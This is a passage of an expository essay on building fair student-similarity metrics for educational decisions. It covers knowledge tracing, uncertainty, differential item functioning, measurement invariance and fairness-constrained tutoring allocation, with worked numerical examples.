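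Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. It has four numbers for each skill: the chance that a student knows it at the start, the chance of learning it at each attempt, the chance of guessing right without knowing it, and the chance of a slip, which is a wrong answer from someone who does know it. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = P(know) × (1 − slip) + (1 − P(know)) × guess

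Suppose the starting chance of knowing the skill is 0.40, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, slips happen 10% of the time and the chance of learning is 0.15. Ana's chance of answering the first question correctly is 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. If she answers correctly, the probability that she knew the skill rises to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, then to 0.79 after allowing for what she may have learned from the attempt. A second correct answer raises it to 0.95, the traditional threshold for mastery. If Ben gets the first question wrong, his probability falls to 0.22.

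Ana and Ben started with identical probabilities and are 0.57 apart after one question each, although a quarter of correct first answers in this example are guesses. A college that used these probabilities as a distance would need several more answers before trusting it.

It would also have to choose a model. Meng and colleagues applied six models to four public datasets, counting each student practising one skill as a case. On records of American middle-school mathematics practice, a threshold of 0.80 let students advance in 88.9% of cases under the Bayesian model and in 11.3% under the neural model Deep Knowledge Tracing. The Bayesian model estimates the probability that the student knows the skill, while the neural models estimate the probability that the next answer will be correct. Rescaling the neural output can make it a more accurate forecast of answers, but as Meng and colleagues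 point out, it still isn't the probability that the student knows the skill.

Two students who are 0.10 apart under one model may therefore be much closer or farther apart under the other, even with the same answers. Deep Knowledge Tracing was more accurate on the mathematics records. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it gave the correct one a higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 57% for the Bayesian model and 50% for chance. But the Bayesian output is closer in meaning to the quantity needed for a distance based on preparedness, so accuracy doesn't clearly settle which model to use. More answers per student would help both models, but the college would still have to decide which output it wants.

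### Using the uncertainty in the distance

Some newer models report a range of possible knowledge instead of one number. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *KeenKT* that a single number cannot distinguish ability from carelessness, and they represent each student's knowledge as a probability distribution. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Knowledge Tracing*, also use a distribution, a bell curve whose centre represents what the student knows and whose width represents the uncertainty. They separate uncertainty that more information could reduce from the randomness of slips and lucky guesses. They also train their model on altered histories that imitate these slips and guesses, so that it learns not to overreact to them.

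Cheng and colleagues compare these curves by their Wasserstein distance. For two one-dimensional bell curves with centres m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

W = √((m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²)

They use this distance inside the model to decide which earlier answers matter for the next question. It would be a poor choice for fairness between students, even though it takes account of both knowledge and uncertainty. Suppose Ana and Dev both have an estimate of 62, but the standard deviation is 5 for Ana and 15 for Dev, who has just transferred. The formula puts them 10 points apart, so the college could give Dev a chance of a tutor 0.10 lower than Ana's merely because it knows less about him. Students with thin records include those who transferred, fell ill or missed quizzes because of work.

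A safer method is to subtract a margin for error, since, as Ilvento observed, a college can safely underestimate a distance. The college could take the difference between two students' scores, subtract twice the error in that difference, and set the result to zero if it is negative. If Ana and Cara score 62 and 30, the distance between them depends on how many quizzes those scores come from:

| Quizzes averaged | Difference minus twice the error | Distance |
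|---|---|---|
| 1 | below zero | 0 |
| 2 | 2 points | 0.02 |
| 4 | 11 points | 0.11 |
| 8 | 17 points | 0.17 |
| 32 | 24.5 points | 0.245 |

With one quiz, the college would have to give Ana and Cara the same chance of a tutor, but with eight it could give Cara a chance up to 0.17 higher. In this scheme, more assessment gives the college more freedom to treat students differently, because it can show that they differ. This caution disadvantages students like Cara, because the college cannot fully act on their greater need until it has more evidence. Even with the margin, the estimated distance would be too large for up to about 5% of pairs, which could mean some 25,000 pairs among 1,000 students.

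The college could also leave uncertain cases to an adviser. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, tested this idea on three neural models of knowledge tracing, using answers from the mathematics platform Eedi. They ran each model repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off and measured how much the predictions varied. Setting aside the most variable fifth of predictions raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The predictions set aside were wrong about one and a half times as often as the others. Only 16% to 17% of predictions for the weakest quarter of students were set aside, so the method did not simply refer weak students to teachers.

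Mitton and colleagues also tried an uncertainty measure from item response theory, which flagged answers whose predicted chance of being correct was near 50%. It improved the models' ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones by only about a fifth as much as their own measure did. Question difficulty, student ability and the topics each student had covered together explained at most 23% of the neural models' uncertainty. Mitton and colleagues take this as evidence that simpler measures can't replace theirs. The unexplained uncertainty is also a drawback for a college, since an adviser could not easily tell Ben why the system's prediction about him was uncertain. They have not tested the method in a classroom, and it measures uncertainty about the next answer, which is narrower than preparedness for a course.

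### More records, little more accuracy

Tutoring programs record every attempt, hint and pause, so a college might hope to measure preparedness without giving extra tests. Gao, Leon and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data*, tried to predict later test scores from such logs. They studied 739 children in Uganda who used a reading game and two groups of American students (2,644 and 428) who used the mathematics programs MATHia and iReady.

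The first two to five hours of logs predicted the later scores about as well as the full logs did. On MATHia, students averaged 586 recorded events in the first two hours and 8,738 over the full period, but the additional records barely improved the predictions. In the reading game, the full logs predicted scores less accurately than the early logs. Gao and colleagues suggest that the later data may add noise.

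On iReady, a test at the start predicted final scores better than the logs did. The test explained up to 66% of the variation in final scores, compared with 41% for the best model using three hours of logs and 47% for the best model using the full logs. Combining the test with the full logs raised the figure to 68%. In the reading game, the starting test and five hours of logs each explained about 40%, and together they explained 44%.

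Predictions that were good on average also included many mistakes about individuals. When the MATHia model predicted from two hours of logs that a student would fall short of the state's passing level, it was right 74% of the time, but it identified only 44% of the students who did fall short.

Logs contain some signal, but they add little for a college that already gives a decent test. They also include behaviour that advisers may not want to count. Gao and colleagues, for example, used the number of pauses longer than five minutes as a feature. Counting these pauses would increase the distance between a student who stops to look after a younger brother and an equally prepared student who works in a quiet room.

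### What 12,942 variables could not predict

The best-known test of rich data about children is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Researchers had followed families in large American cities since a child's birth around 2000, interviewing parents, teachers and children and testing the children at home. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They released six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families and asked the teams to predict them for the rest.

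The best prediction of school grades explained about 20% of the variation. A simple model did only slightly worse using four variables: the mother's race, marital status and education at the child's birth, and a measure of the child's school performance at age nine. The teams used many different techniques, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

Kizilcec and Lee cite this result as a warning about the limits of prediction, but it is weaker evidence against their hope for a metric. The children reported their own grades, six years after the last background data were collected, and the study included nothing like weekly quizzes. More importantly, failing to predict how students will do later does not show that they cannot be measured now.

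Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, help to separate the two. They divide the average squared error of any prediction into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose records are identical. Learning error is the difference between the model's prediction and the average outcome of those people. More cases or a better algorithm can reduce learning error but not irreducible error, which shrinks only if researchers change the task, for instance by recording something new.

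To find out where the irreducible part comes from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the most accurate model predicted. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term being measured he had moved his lessons to the basement and played video games there. His mother ended this, and his grades recovered. A girl they call Bella began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed.

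Such events make grades hard to predict, but they are not a reason to reject a distance between students. If Bella and another girl were equally prepared at nine, a school that treated them alike at that age was fair, whatever happened to Bella's family later. A preparedness score could have a reliability of 0.89 and still explain only 20% of the variation in grades six years later.

Other sources of error do count against a metric. At nine, a girl called Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. In her interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Every child who chose that option looked the same in the data, so a distance built on the answer would have treated very different childhoods as identical. Weak prediction also matters more if the college has chosen the risk of dropping out as its construct,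 because an inaccurate estimate of that risk then makes the distance inaccurate too.

### Good prediction in Wisconsin

A score can also predict well but be a bad metric. Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012, using more than 40 features to estimate each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined the system's predictions for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. When one student in a pair graduated and the other didn't, the system gave the graduate the higher chance 80% of the time.

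Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models. One used all the features, including test scores and attendance. The other used only features of the student's surroundings, such as school size and the district's median income. They compared the riskiest 11% of students according to each model, since the state's system labelled about that share high-risk. Of the students picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the other. Individual records added little because dropping out in Wisconsin is so concentrated in a few poor city districts. Five schools, out of more than 500, accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

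Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the state could direct help to schools and districts instead of to individuals. That may well be the right way to spend money, although they warn against assuming that the pattern holds in places very unlike Wisconsin. But the second model would be useless as a distance between students, because it gives everyone in a district the same score. The best- and worst-prepared students there would be at distance zero. The college's metric has to separate students in the same classroom, and a model can forecast dropout across a state without doing so.

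Even the original scores would have been a misleading measure of distance between students. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the system gave white students an average predicted chance of about 0.35 and other students about 0.60. Students who were equally likely to graduate thus differed by an average of 0.25 between the two groups, and a school working down the list would have reached the white students first. The system's margin of error was about 0.03 for almost every student, so it did little to show which scores were doubtful.

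It is also unclear whether good prediction helped anyone graduate. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label, who were otherwise nearly alike. The label may have raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but the plausible range was from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores before the system ended in 2023. Kizilcec and Lee describe a large experiment in online higher education in which machine learning chose the kind of support each student received. Students did no better than when everyone got the same kind or a random one. A college may know that Cara is likely to leave and still not know whether a tutor would help her stay.

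### The price of more data

This kind of measurement can harm students even when it is accurate. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, because it continues a long history of stigmatising "dropouts". The paper also compares such prediction to surveillance. Former Wisconsin students made a similar complaint in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). One of them, Kennise Perry, said of the high-risk label, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." Kizilcec and Lee note that teachers may expect less of flagged students and so worsen those students' results. A college could avoid some of this harm by using preparedness scores only to check its decisions for fairness and not showing them to teachers.

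Consent is a harder problem. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 generally requires a student's consent before a college discloses records to outsiders, but staff with a legitimate educational interest may use them without consent. Ben may therefore never learn that the college uses his old quiz results to help decide whom to compare him with. European data protection law requires institutions to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose. Under that rule, a college would struggle to justify keeping a record of every click if one test measures preparedness equally well.

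Privacy can also limit the data available for the metric. The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge withheld genetic and geographic data to protect the families. A college that lets students opt out will have less evidence about those who do, so the cautious distance would require it to treat them much like everyone else. That seems fair, since it doesn't punish them for opting out.

Frequent assessment may change what it measures, too. If students know that every quiz affects who gets a tutor, some will feel constantly examined, and those who badly want a tutor will have a reason to answer wrongly. Practice quizzes are useful partly because mistakes on them have no consequences. The college could leave practice quizzes out of the distance and rely on a few longer tests. It would have fewer scores, but they would probably reflect what students know more accurately.

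## Checking that the distance means the same across groups

A score can be almost free of random error and still understate how prepared one group of students is. Suppose the college's quizzes are so wordy that they lower multilingual students' scores by 10 points. Farah is multilingual and exactly as prepared as Ana, so her average settles at 52 while Ana's settles at 62.

More quizzes don't remove the 10 points and can make matters worse. Suppose the college subtracts a margin of twice the random error from each difference. With eight quizzes, the margin is 15 points, so the distance between Ana and Farah is 0. With 80 quizzes, the margin shrinks to about 5 points and the distance grows to 0.05, which makes the college confident of a difference that doesn't exist.

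The same bias hides real differences. Hana, also multilingual, has a true preparedness of 72 but scores 62, so the metric puts her at distance 0 from Ana when they should be 0.10 apart. Only distances within a group are right, because the bias is the same for all its members. The college's reliability check cannot detect the bias, because Farah loses 10 points on both the odd-numbered and the even-numbered quizzes.

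### Testing one question

Testing specialists look for this kind of bias one question at a time. They speak of differential item functioning, or DIF, when students of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) describes a standard check, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which sorts students into bands by score and compares the groups within each band. Here are invented results for one word problem:

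| Total score | English-only students, right / wrong | Multilingual students, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 59 | 30 / 20 | 40 / 60 |
| 60 to 79 | 80 / 20 | 32 / 18 |

In the lower band, 60% of English-only students and 40% of multilingual students got the problem right. In the upper band, the figures were 80% and 64%. The procedure combines the bands into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(A × D / T) / Σ(B × C / T)

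A and B are the numbers of English-only students who answered right and wrong, C and D are the same for multilingual students, and T is the total number of students in the band. The result is (12 + 9.6) / (5.33 + 4.27) = 2.25. Among students with comparable scores, the odds of a right answer are 2.25 times as high for English-only students as for multilingual students.

Comparing overall success rates would have been misleading. If both groups had got 60% right in the lower band and 80% in the upper, the question would show no DIF. English-only students would still have done better overall, by 73% to 67%, because more of them are in the upper band.

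A flagged question is not necessarily unfair. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) points out that a flag establishes only an association between group and performance. In its example, girls do worse than boys of equal ability on a question about basketball, and the cause may be how familiar they are with the game. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) adds that keeping a flagged question may be reasonable if the extra trait it measures belongs to the construct. For a course taught from an English textbook, the college might decide that reading is part of preparedness. For a distance based on algebra alone, it should rewrite the word problem. *Refining Effect-Size Measures* also warns that different detection methods can disagree about which questions to flag.

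### From questions to courses

*Gaining Insights into Group-Level Course Difficulty via Differential Course Functioning* (Baucks, Schmucker and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to whole courses. It uses the grades of 20,075 students in six majors at a large public university in the United States, and treats each course as a question that a student answers correctly by getting an A. It estimates each student's general level from all their grades, then tests whether students at the same level but from different groups had different chances of an A.

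Among economics majors, the share of A grades differed significantly between transfer students and others in 17 of 48 courses, but in only 4 after accounting for students' general level. Between economics and computer science majors, 23 courses differed, and 18 of these were easier for the computer science majors, mostly courses close to their own subject. A college that used the statistics grade as evidence of general preparedness would therefore underrate economics majors.

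The check needs about 350 students in each group to reliably detect a gap of 12 percentage points, according to simulations by Baucks and colleagues. Transfer students made up roughly a tenth of their data, or about 60 in a course of average size, so the check may have missed some moderate gaps. The small number of transfer students doesn't explain the whole fall from 17 courses to 4, because the raw comparison used the same students.

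A second example shows how easily researchers can read too much into a flagged question. In *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, Naylor, Tahir and colleagues (2026) compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 in Johannesburg on a widely used physics test, and reported high DIF on 14 of its 30 questions. Their statistical test compares students with the same estimated skills, but they graded the size of each difference by overall success rates, which would also differ if one group knew more physics. The 14 questions deserve inspection, but their number doesn't measure how biased the test is.

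### When the total score is biased too

All these checks need a way to identify students of equal ability, usually their total score. If every question understates multilingual students' ability by the same 10 points, their total is 10 points too low as well. The college then matches Farah, who scores 52, with English-only students who score 52 but are less prepared than she is. Farah and these students do about equally well on every question, so the check doesn't detect the bias.

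Leaving the question under study out of the total doesn't help, since the other questions have the same bias. Removing flagged questions and repeating the check helps only if the remaining questions are unbiased.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that this is a limit of the data and not just of one procedure. They take five questions and measure how much easier each one is for a second group of equal ability. The unit is the logit, the logarithm of the odds; a gain of 0.8 logits turns a 50% chance of success into 69%. The two rows below predict exactly the same answers from every student:

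| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Second group's average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | as estimated |
| Second account | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 higher |

In the first account, questions 4 and 5 favour the second group. In the second account, that group is more able and questions 1 to 4 are biased against it. Question 5 is 0.8 logits easier than question 1 for this group in both rows, so the answers show how the questions compare with one another, but not which of them are biased.

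A tester has to make an assumption to choose between the accounts. One option is to assume that a particular question, called an anchor, is fair and measure the others against it. A tester who wrongly picks question 5 as the anchor ends up with the second account. Another option is to prefer the account with the least total bias, which here is the first (1.4 logits against 2.6). If all the questions are equally good at separating strong from weak students, this amounts to assuming that the median question is fair. It works if most of the questions are fair. If three of the five had the same bias against multilingual students, those three would appear fair and the two fair ones would appear to favour multilingual students.

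An experiment can avoid the need to find an anchor first. The college could rewrite its quizzes in plain language and give each student the plain or the wordy version at random. If the plain version raised multilingual students' scores by 10 points and left other students' scores unchanged, the college would know how much the original wording had lowered multilingual students' scores. However, this kind of experiment only detects causes that somebody thought to vary.

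### Testing the whole scale

Measurement invariance is the broader requirement that a scale relate to the construct in the same way in every group. For a set of quizzes, a simple model is

quiz score = intercept + slope × preparedness + random error

with a separate intercept and slope for each quiz. The two numbers matter to a distance in different ways. If multilingual students have an intercept 10 points lower, distances between the groups are wrong but distances within each group are right. If their slope is 0.8 instead of 1, distances within the group are wrong too. Two multilingual students who are truly 30 points apart would score only 24 points apart, so the Lipschitz condition would hold the college to a stricter standard for them than for an equally different English-only pair.

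A statistician can fit the model to both groups with every slope and intercept free, then force the slopes to match across groups, and then the intercepts. If the fit becomes clearly worse at either step, at least one quiz works differently for the two groups. This test would catch one wordy quiz among seven plain ones, but not eight equally wordy quizzes, because the model would fit those scores just as well with an estimate that multilingual students are 10 points less prepared. Passing the test shows only that the quizzes are consistent with each other across groups, so the college still needs a reason to believe that at least some of them are fair.

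The result also depends on which groups the college compares. Wallin and Huang note that a question may show little DIF by gender or by language and still work differently for multilingual girls. Many studies use coarser groups. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) compares men with everyone else and underrepresented racial groups with everyone else, and acknowledges that these categories are limited. Finer groups contain fewer students, so few colleges have 350 multilingual girls taking the same quiz.

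### Evidence that some students could not produce

The checks so far use answers that students gave, so they cannot cover a course that a school never taught. Kizilcec and Lee warn that an admissions model that counts grades in Advanced Placement courses (American college-level courses for school pupils) can be biased against applicants, more often from low-income districts, whose schools don't offer them.

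Suppose the college adds 5 points to the preparedness score for each advanced course a student has passed. Ana passed two and rises from 62 to 72. Ben's school offered none, so he stays at 60, and the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.12. The college could count the share of available courses that each student took, but Ben's share would be zero out of zero. It could ignore advanced courses, but then the distance would leave out a real difference between Ana and a classmate who chose not to take them.

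Giving Ana and Ben the same placement test would be better. If they do equally well, Ben is as prepared as Ana, and the missing courses only left his record with less evidence of it. If Ben does worse on topics nobody taught him, the unequal opportunity has produced a real difference in preparedness. That difference should count when the college places students in courses, but Friedler and colleagues' worldviews differ on whether it should count in admissions.

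Records from learning software raise a similar difficulty. A college might treat minutes of online practice as a sign of preparation, but a student without internet access at home may download the exercises at the library and do them on paper. The software then records twenty minutes for that student and three hours for a classmate who works online. To check for this, the college could give a supervised test and, among students with equal results, compare the recorded practice time of those with and without internet access at home. This check works the same way as the one for a single question and has the same weakness, since it depends on the supervised test being fair to both groups.

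Some records are missing entirely. Kizilcec and Lee expect this to be more common among non-traditional students, who may lack standardised test scores or records from other learning software. Analysts often fill in missing values with an average. If the college did this with admission scores, it would put all students without a score at distance zero from each other on that feature, however different they were. It would also assume that they resemble the students who took the test.

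A program trained on one group of students may work less well on another. An early example is affect detectors, programs that infer states such as boredom or frustration from a pupil's clicks and pauses. Kizilcec and Lee describe one detector that was developed mainly on urban pupils but was eventually going to rural schools as well. Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Population validity for educational data mining models*, found that models trained on urban pupils worked better on suburban pupils than on rural ones, and models trained on suburban pupils worked better on urban pupils than on rural ones. Training on all three groups helped, but did not produce a model that worked equally well for everyone.

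Later evidence is more encouraging. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) trained a detector on a year of data from 69,174 students using an online mathematics platform. Models trained on one group did about as well on the others, and training a separate model for each group helped only slightly. The researchers grouped students by demographics and platform use, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding about rural schools. A college would have to test a detector on its own students.

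Equal accuracy across groups would not show that the distance means the same thing for each group. If the boredom detector learned from classroom observers' notes, and the observers tended to mistake quiet rural pupils for bored ones, the detector could repeat the mistake and still score well when checked against those notes.

### Placing one group among the other

If the checks suggest that scores are not comparable across groups, the college can keep the distances within each group and look for another way to connect the groups. Dwork and colleagues propose first building the metric for people outside the protected group, then using human judgement to give each member of the protected group the same position as someone already in the metric.

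Suppose the college has a distance between its English-only students. An adviser who has worked through some algebra with Farah judges that Ana is Farah's counterpart. Farah is then at distance 0 from Ana and takes on Ana's distances to everyone else, including 0.32 to Cara, regardless of her own quiz average.

Dwork and colleagues connect this to metric labelling, a problem in computer science. Here the English-only students are the labels, and a program assigns one to each multilingual student. In the usual form of the problem, the program weighs the evidence about each student against a preference for giving related students nearby labels. Advisers might therefore need to place only some of the students themselves.

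The proposal assumes that every multilingual student has a counterpart and that somebody can identify that counterpart. It also judges multilingual students by a metric built only from the other group. Such a metric would leave out any quality that varies only among multilingual students, such as how well they know mathematical terms in English. If advisers underrate multilingual students, they will pick counterparts who are too weak and reintroduce the bias.

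### Ranking students within their own groups

Lahoti and colleagues use within-group rankings where they think people can't fairly compare individuals across groups. On criminal-risk records, for example, they linked African-American defendants to defendants outside that group when both were in the same tenth of their own group's risk scores.

Suppose Ana's 62 is the median score among English-only students and Farah's 52 is the median among multilingual students. The method treats them as equals because both are in the middle of their groups. Whether that is right depends on what causes the 10-point gap.

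| Source of the 10 points | Farah's true preparedness | True distance from Ana | Distance implied by equal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the quizzes | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Half from the quizzes | 57 | 0.05 | 0 |
| None from the quizzes | 52 | 0.10 | 0 |

The method gives the same answer in every row because ranking within groups removes any difference between the groups, real or not. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge the assumption, writing that the links hold "irrespective of their true risk". A college that uses the method therefore adopts the "we're all equal" worldview, as a belief or as a policy.

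The assumption that both groups are equally prepared is least plausible when they reached the college by different routes. If the college admits transfer students only with excellent grades but takes most other applicants, the median transfer student is probably better prepared than the median student among the rest, yet comparing ranks within each group would treat the two as equal. Ranks are also unstable in small groups, since one new student in a group of ten can move several others into a different tenth.

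Lahoti and colleagues tested a version of the idea on simulated applicants to graduate school. They raised one group's supplementary scores, such as those from admission tests, by one standard deviation, as if its members could afford coaching and retakes. The increase did not change the applicants' ability to finish the degree. A simulated expert judged two people similar if they fell in the same band of predicted success, calculated separately for each group. The model that learned from these judgements predicted degree completion more accurately than a model using the original data.

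This is the first row of the table, because the researchers had built equal ability into the simulation. On real records of crime and reoffending, giving more weight to the fairness judgements lowered overall accuracy by a few percentage points. The researchers suggest that past discrimination in the recorded outcomes may be the reason. That is possible, but the same loss would appear if the groups truly differed, and we cannot tell from the accuracy figures which explanation is right.

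### Asking experts only about pairs from different groups

Tsepenekas, Brugere and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, go back to asking experts, but only for distances between people from different groups. They assume that the college already knows the correct distances within each group and that an expert can state the true distance for any cross-group pair. Their method has four steps:

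1. The college draws a random sample of students from each group.
2. It uses the known distances to choose a few representatives, so that every sampled student has one nearby.
3. An expert gives the distance between each representative in one group and each representative in the other.
4. For any new pair, the college finds each student's closest match in the sample and uses the expert's number for the two matches' representatives.

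If Farah is 0.03 from her representative and Ana is 0.02 from hers, the result for the pair is wrong by at most 0.05. This bound relies on a version of the triangle inequality, which means that if Farah is close to another multilingual student who is close to Ana, then Farah is also fairly close to Ana.

Using representatives cut the number of questions by 80% to 85% on three sets of financial and census records, compared with asking about every sampled pair. On credit card data, the estimated distances were off by 1.6% on average, compared with 3.1% to 3.7% for standard prediction methods. The researchers generated the "true" answers from a formula instead of asking human experts, and they did not test the method on student records.

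At the precision used in the tests, the formula requires about 13,800 people from each group, which makes 190 million pairs. Even after the reduction, an expert would have to answer about 30 million questions. If a college accepted a much higher risk of error, 120 students from each group might be enough. They would form 14,400 pairs, and if the reduction held at this scale, a panel of advisers could answer the remaining 2,000 to 3,000 questions in a few days.

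The method is weakest for unusual students. If Farah is a forty-year-old former engineer and no other multilingual student resembles her, the closest representative will be far from her, and the college will learn little about her from the expert's number. Tsepenekas and colleagues prove that no method working from a limited sample can avoid this. The college could ask an expert about such students directly.

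All three methods rely on the distances within each group being right, and errors in those distances are harder to repair. If some multilingual students went to schools with advanced courses and others did not, a score that counts those courses distorts distances within the group as well as between groups. In the method of Tsepenekas and colleagues, one wrong answer about a representative would also affect every student the representative stands for, so having several experts judge each pair would be worthwhile.

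## Applying the distance to decisions and auditing the result

A college that has a distance can use it to set students' chances of getting a tutor or to correct chances that a model has already produced. It can also use the distance to check a policy somebody else designed, such as a vendor's risk scores.

### The best policy within the limits

Dwork and colleagues treat fairness as a hard limit and let the decision-maker pursue its own goals within it. The decision-maker first states a loss L(x, a) for every person x and outcome a, a number for how bad that outcome would be from its point of view. A linear program then finds the policy that solves

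minimise the average over all x of Σ Mx(a) L(x, a)

subject to D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair

where Mx(a) is the chance that person x gets outcome a, and each person's chances add up to 1.

Suppose the college has one tutor and estimates the benefit of tutoring at 10 for Cara, 4 for Ben and 3 for Ana. Its loss is the benefit it forgoes. Without a fairness rule, Cara would be certain to get the tutor. Under the rule, with the distances from the first example (0.02 between Ana and Ben, 0.32 between Ana and Cara, 0.30 between Ben and Cara), Cara's chance can exceed Ben's by at most 0.30 and Ana's by at most 0.32. The college can add a constraint to the optimization that the three chances sum to 1. The best policy within these limits gives Ana a chance of 0.22, Ben 0.24 and Cara 0.54, and the expected benefit falls from 10 to 7.02.

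For 1,000 students, the program must satisfy limits for 499,500 pairs. It sets chances only for the students on its list, and Dwork and colleagues describe extending the policy to other people as an additional challenge.

The guarantee still holds after any later step that uses only the outcome. If the college draws lots and a clerk then emails the winners, any two students' chances of getting an email still differ by no more than the distance between them. The guarantee may no longer hold if an adviser reopens the files and overrules the draw.

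Total variation, the measure of treatment used so far, depends only on the absolute gap between two people's chances. It gives the same result for chances of 0.01 and 0.03 as for 0.49 and 0.51, although in the first case one student is three times as likely as the other to get, say, a rare scholarship. Dwork and colleagues suggest an alternative, the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's chances of any outcome. By this measure the first gap is 1.10 and the second is 0.04. A college that switched to this measure would have to rescale its distances to match.

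### Repairing chances that already exist

Shah starts from existing scores and calculates how little they need to change. If every pair has a limit, and the distances obey the triangle inequality, the largest change to anyone's score must be at least

½ × the largest value of (gap − distance) over all pairs

and some repair always achieves this. The formula halves the excess because both people can move towards each other. In the original schedule, Ana had a chance of 0.30, Ben 0.70 and Cara 0.80.

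| Pair | Original gap | Distance | Excess | Gap after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Ana and Cara | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.10 | 0.30 | none | 0.20 |

The largest excess is 0.38, so someone's chance must change by at least 0.19. Shah's repair raises Ana's chance to 0.49 and lowers Ben's to 0.51 and Cara's to 0.71, after which all three pairs comply.

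Cara's 0.71 is the midpoint between her original 0.80 and 0.62, the most she could have if Ana stayed at 0.30, since the distance between them is 0.32. But Ana's chance rises to 0.49, so the cut to Cara's is unnecessary. With Ana at 0.49 and Ben at 0.51, Cara could have any chance from 0.61 to 0.81 without breaking a limit or changing by more than 0.19.

Shah also describes a second criterion, which chooses the repair with the smallest total squared change among those with the smallest maximum change. It would leave Cara at 0.80 and keep the expected number of tutors at 1.80, whereas the midpoint reduces that number to 1.71. The college should probably use this criterion, because the midpoint gives the least prepared student less help without making the schedule any fairer.

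If the college sets limits for only some pairs, those limits can also restrict other pairs. Limits of 0.02 for Ana and Ben and 0.30 for Ben and Cara keep Ana and Cara within 0.32. Shah's method therefore replaces each distance with the smallest total along any chain of limits linking the two people before applying the formula.

### What compliance cost in Shah's tests

Shah also trained models to predict reoffending from the Broward County records. Training penalised, but did not forbid, differences between two defendants' predictions that were too large for the distance between them. One version used a loose tolerance of 0.10 for both groups of defendants, and another used the two panels' median tolerances, 0.039 and 0.063. Shah checked every model against the panels' medians.

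Tightening the tolerances cut the share of sampled pairs in violation from 22.1% to 3.4%, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The loss in accuracy is small, not much larger than the typical variation between the five training runs (about 0.6 percentage points). Using 0.039 for both groups cut violations further, to 1.9%, and lowered accuracy to 66.6%.

This test used a slightly modified version of the distance that Shah had fitted to the annotators' answers. Two risk scores from COMPAS replaced the degree of the charge and the defendant's sex, while the weights stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows the trade-offs of satisfying a distance of this form, but the annotators never endorsed this particular one.

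Shah compared retraining with a much cruder method, which moves every score towards one half:

new score = 0.5 + α × (old score − 0.5)

With α = 0.5, every gap halves. When Shah applied this to the loosely trained model, violations fell to 2.0%. Accuracy stayed at 68.1% because no score crossed the cut-off of 0.5. With α = 0.1, Shah found no violations.

Shrinking the scores worsens the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and predicting 0.5 for everyone gives 0.25. With α = 0.1, shrinking raised the loosely trained model's Brier score from 0.2113 to 0.2439, so its probabilities were barely more informative than a constant. At about 2% violations, however, retraining gave only a slightly better Brier score than shrinking (0.2220 against 0.2243) and was less accurate. Much of what a college achieves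 by training for fairness may therefore come from moving its scores closer together.

In the tutoring example, α = 0.05 gives Ana a 0.49 chance of getting a tutor, Ben 0.51 and Cara 0.515. All three pairs comply, but Cara's greater need now hardly affects her chance. If the college gave a tutor to everyone above 0.5, Ben would certainly get one and Ana would not, as before the shrinking. An auditor therefore has to check each person's chance under the final decision as well as the scores behind it.

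Because a distance has no direction, a college could also reverse the order of the scores, as Räz notes in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023). If the college subtracts each repaired chance from 1, Ana gets 0.51, Ben 0.49 and Cara 0.29. The gaps between students stay the same, but Cara, the least prepared, is now the least likely to get help.

### One repair for several possible standards

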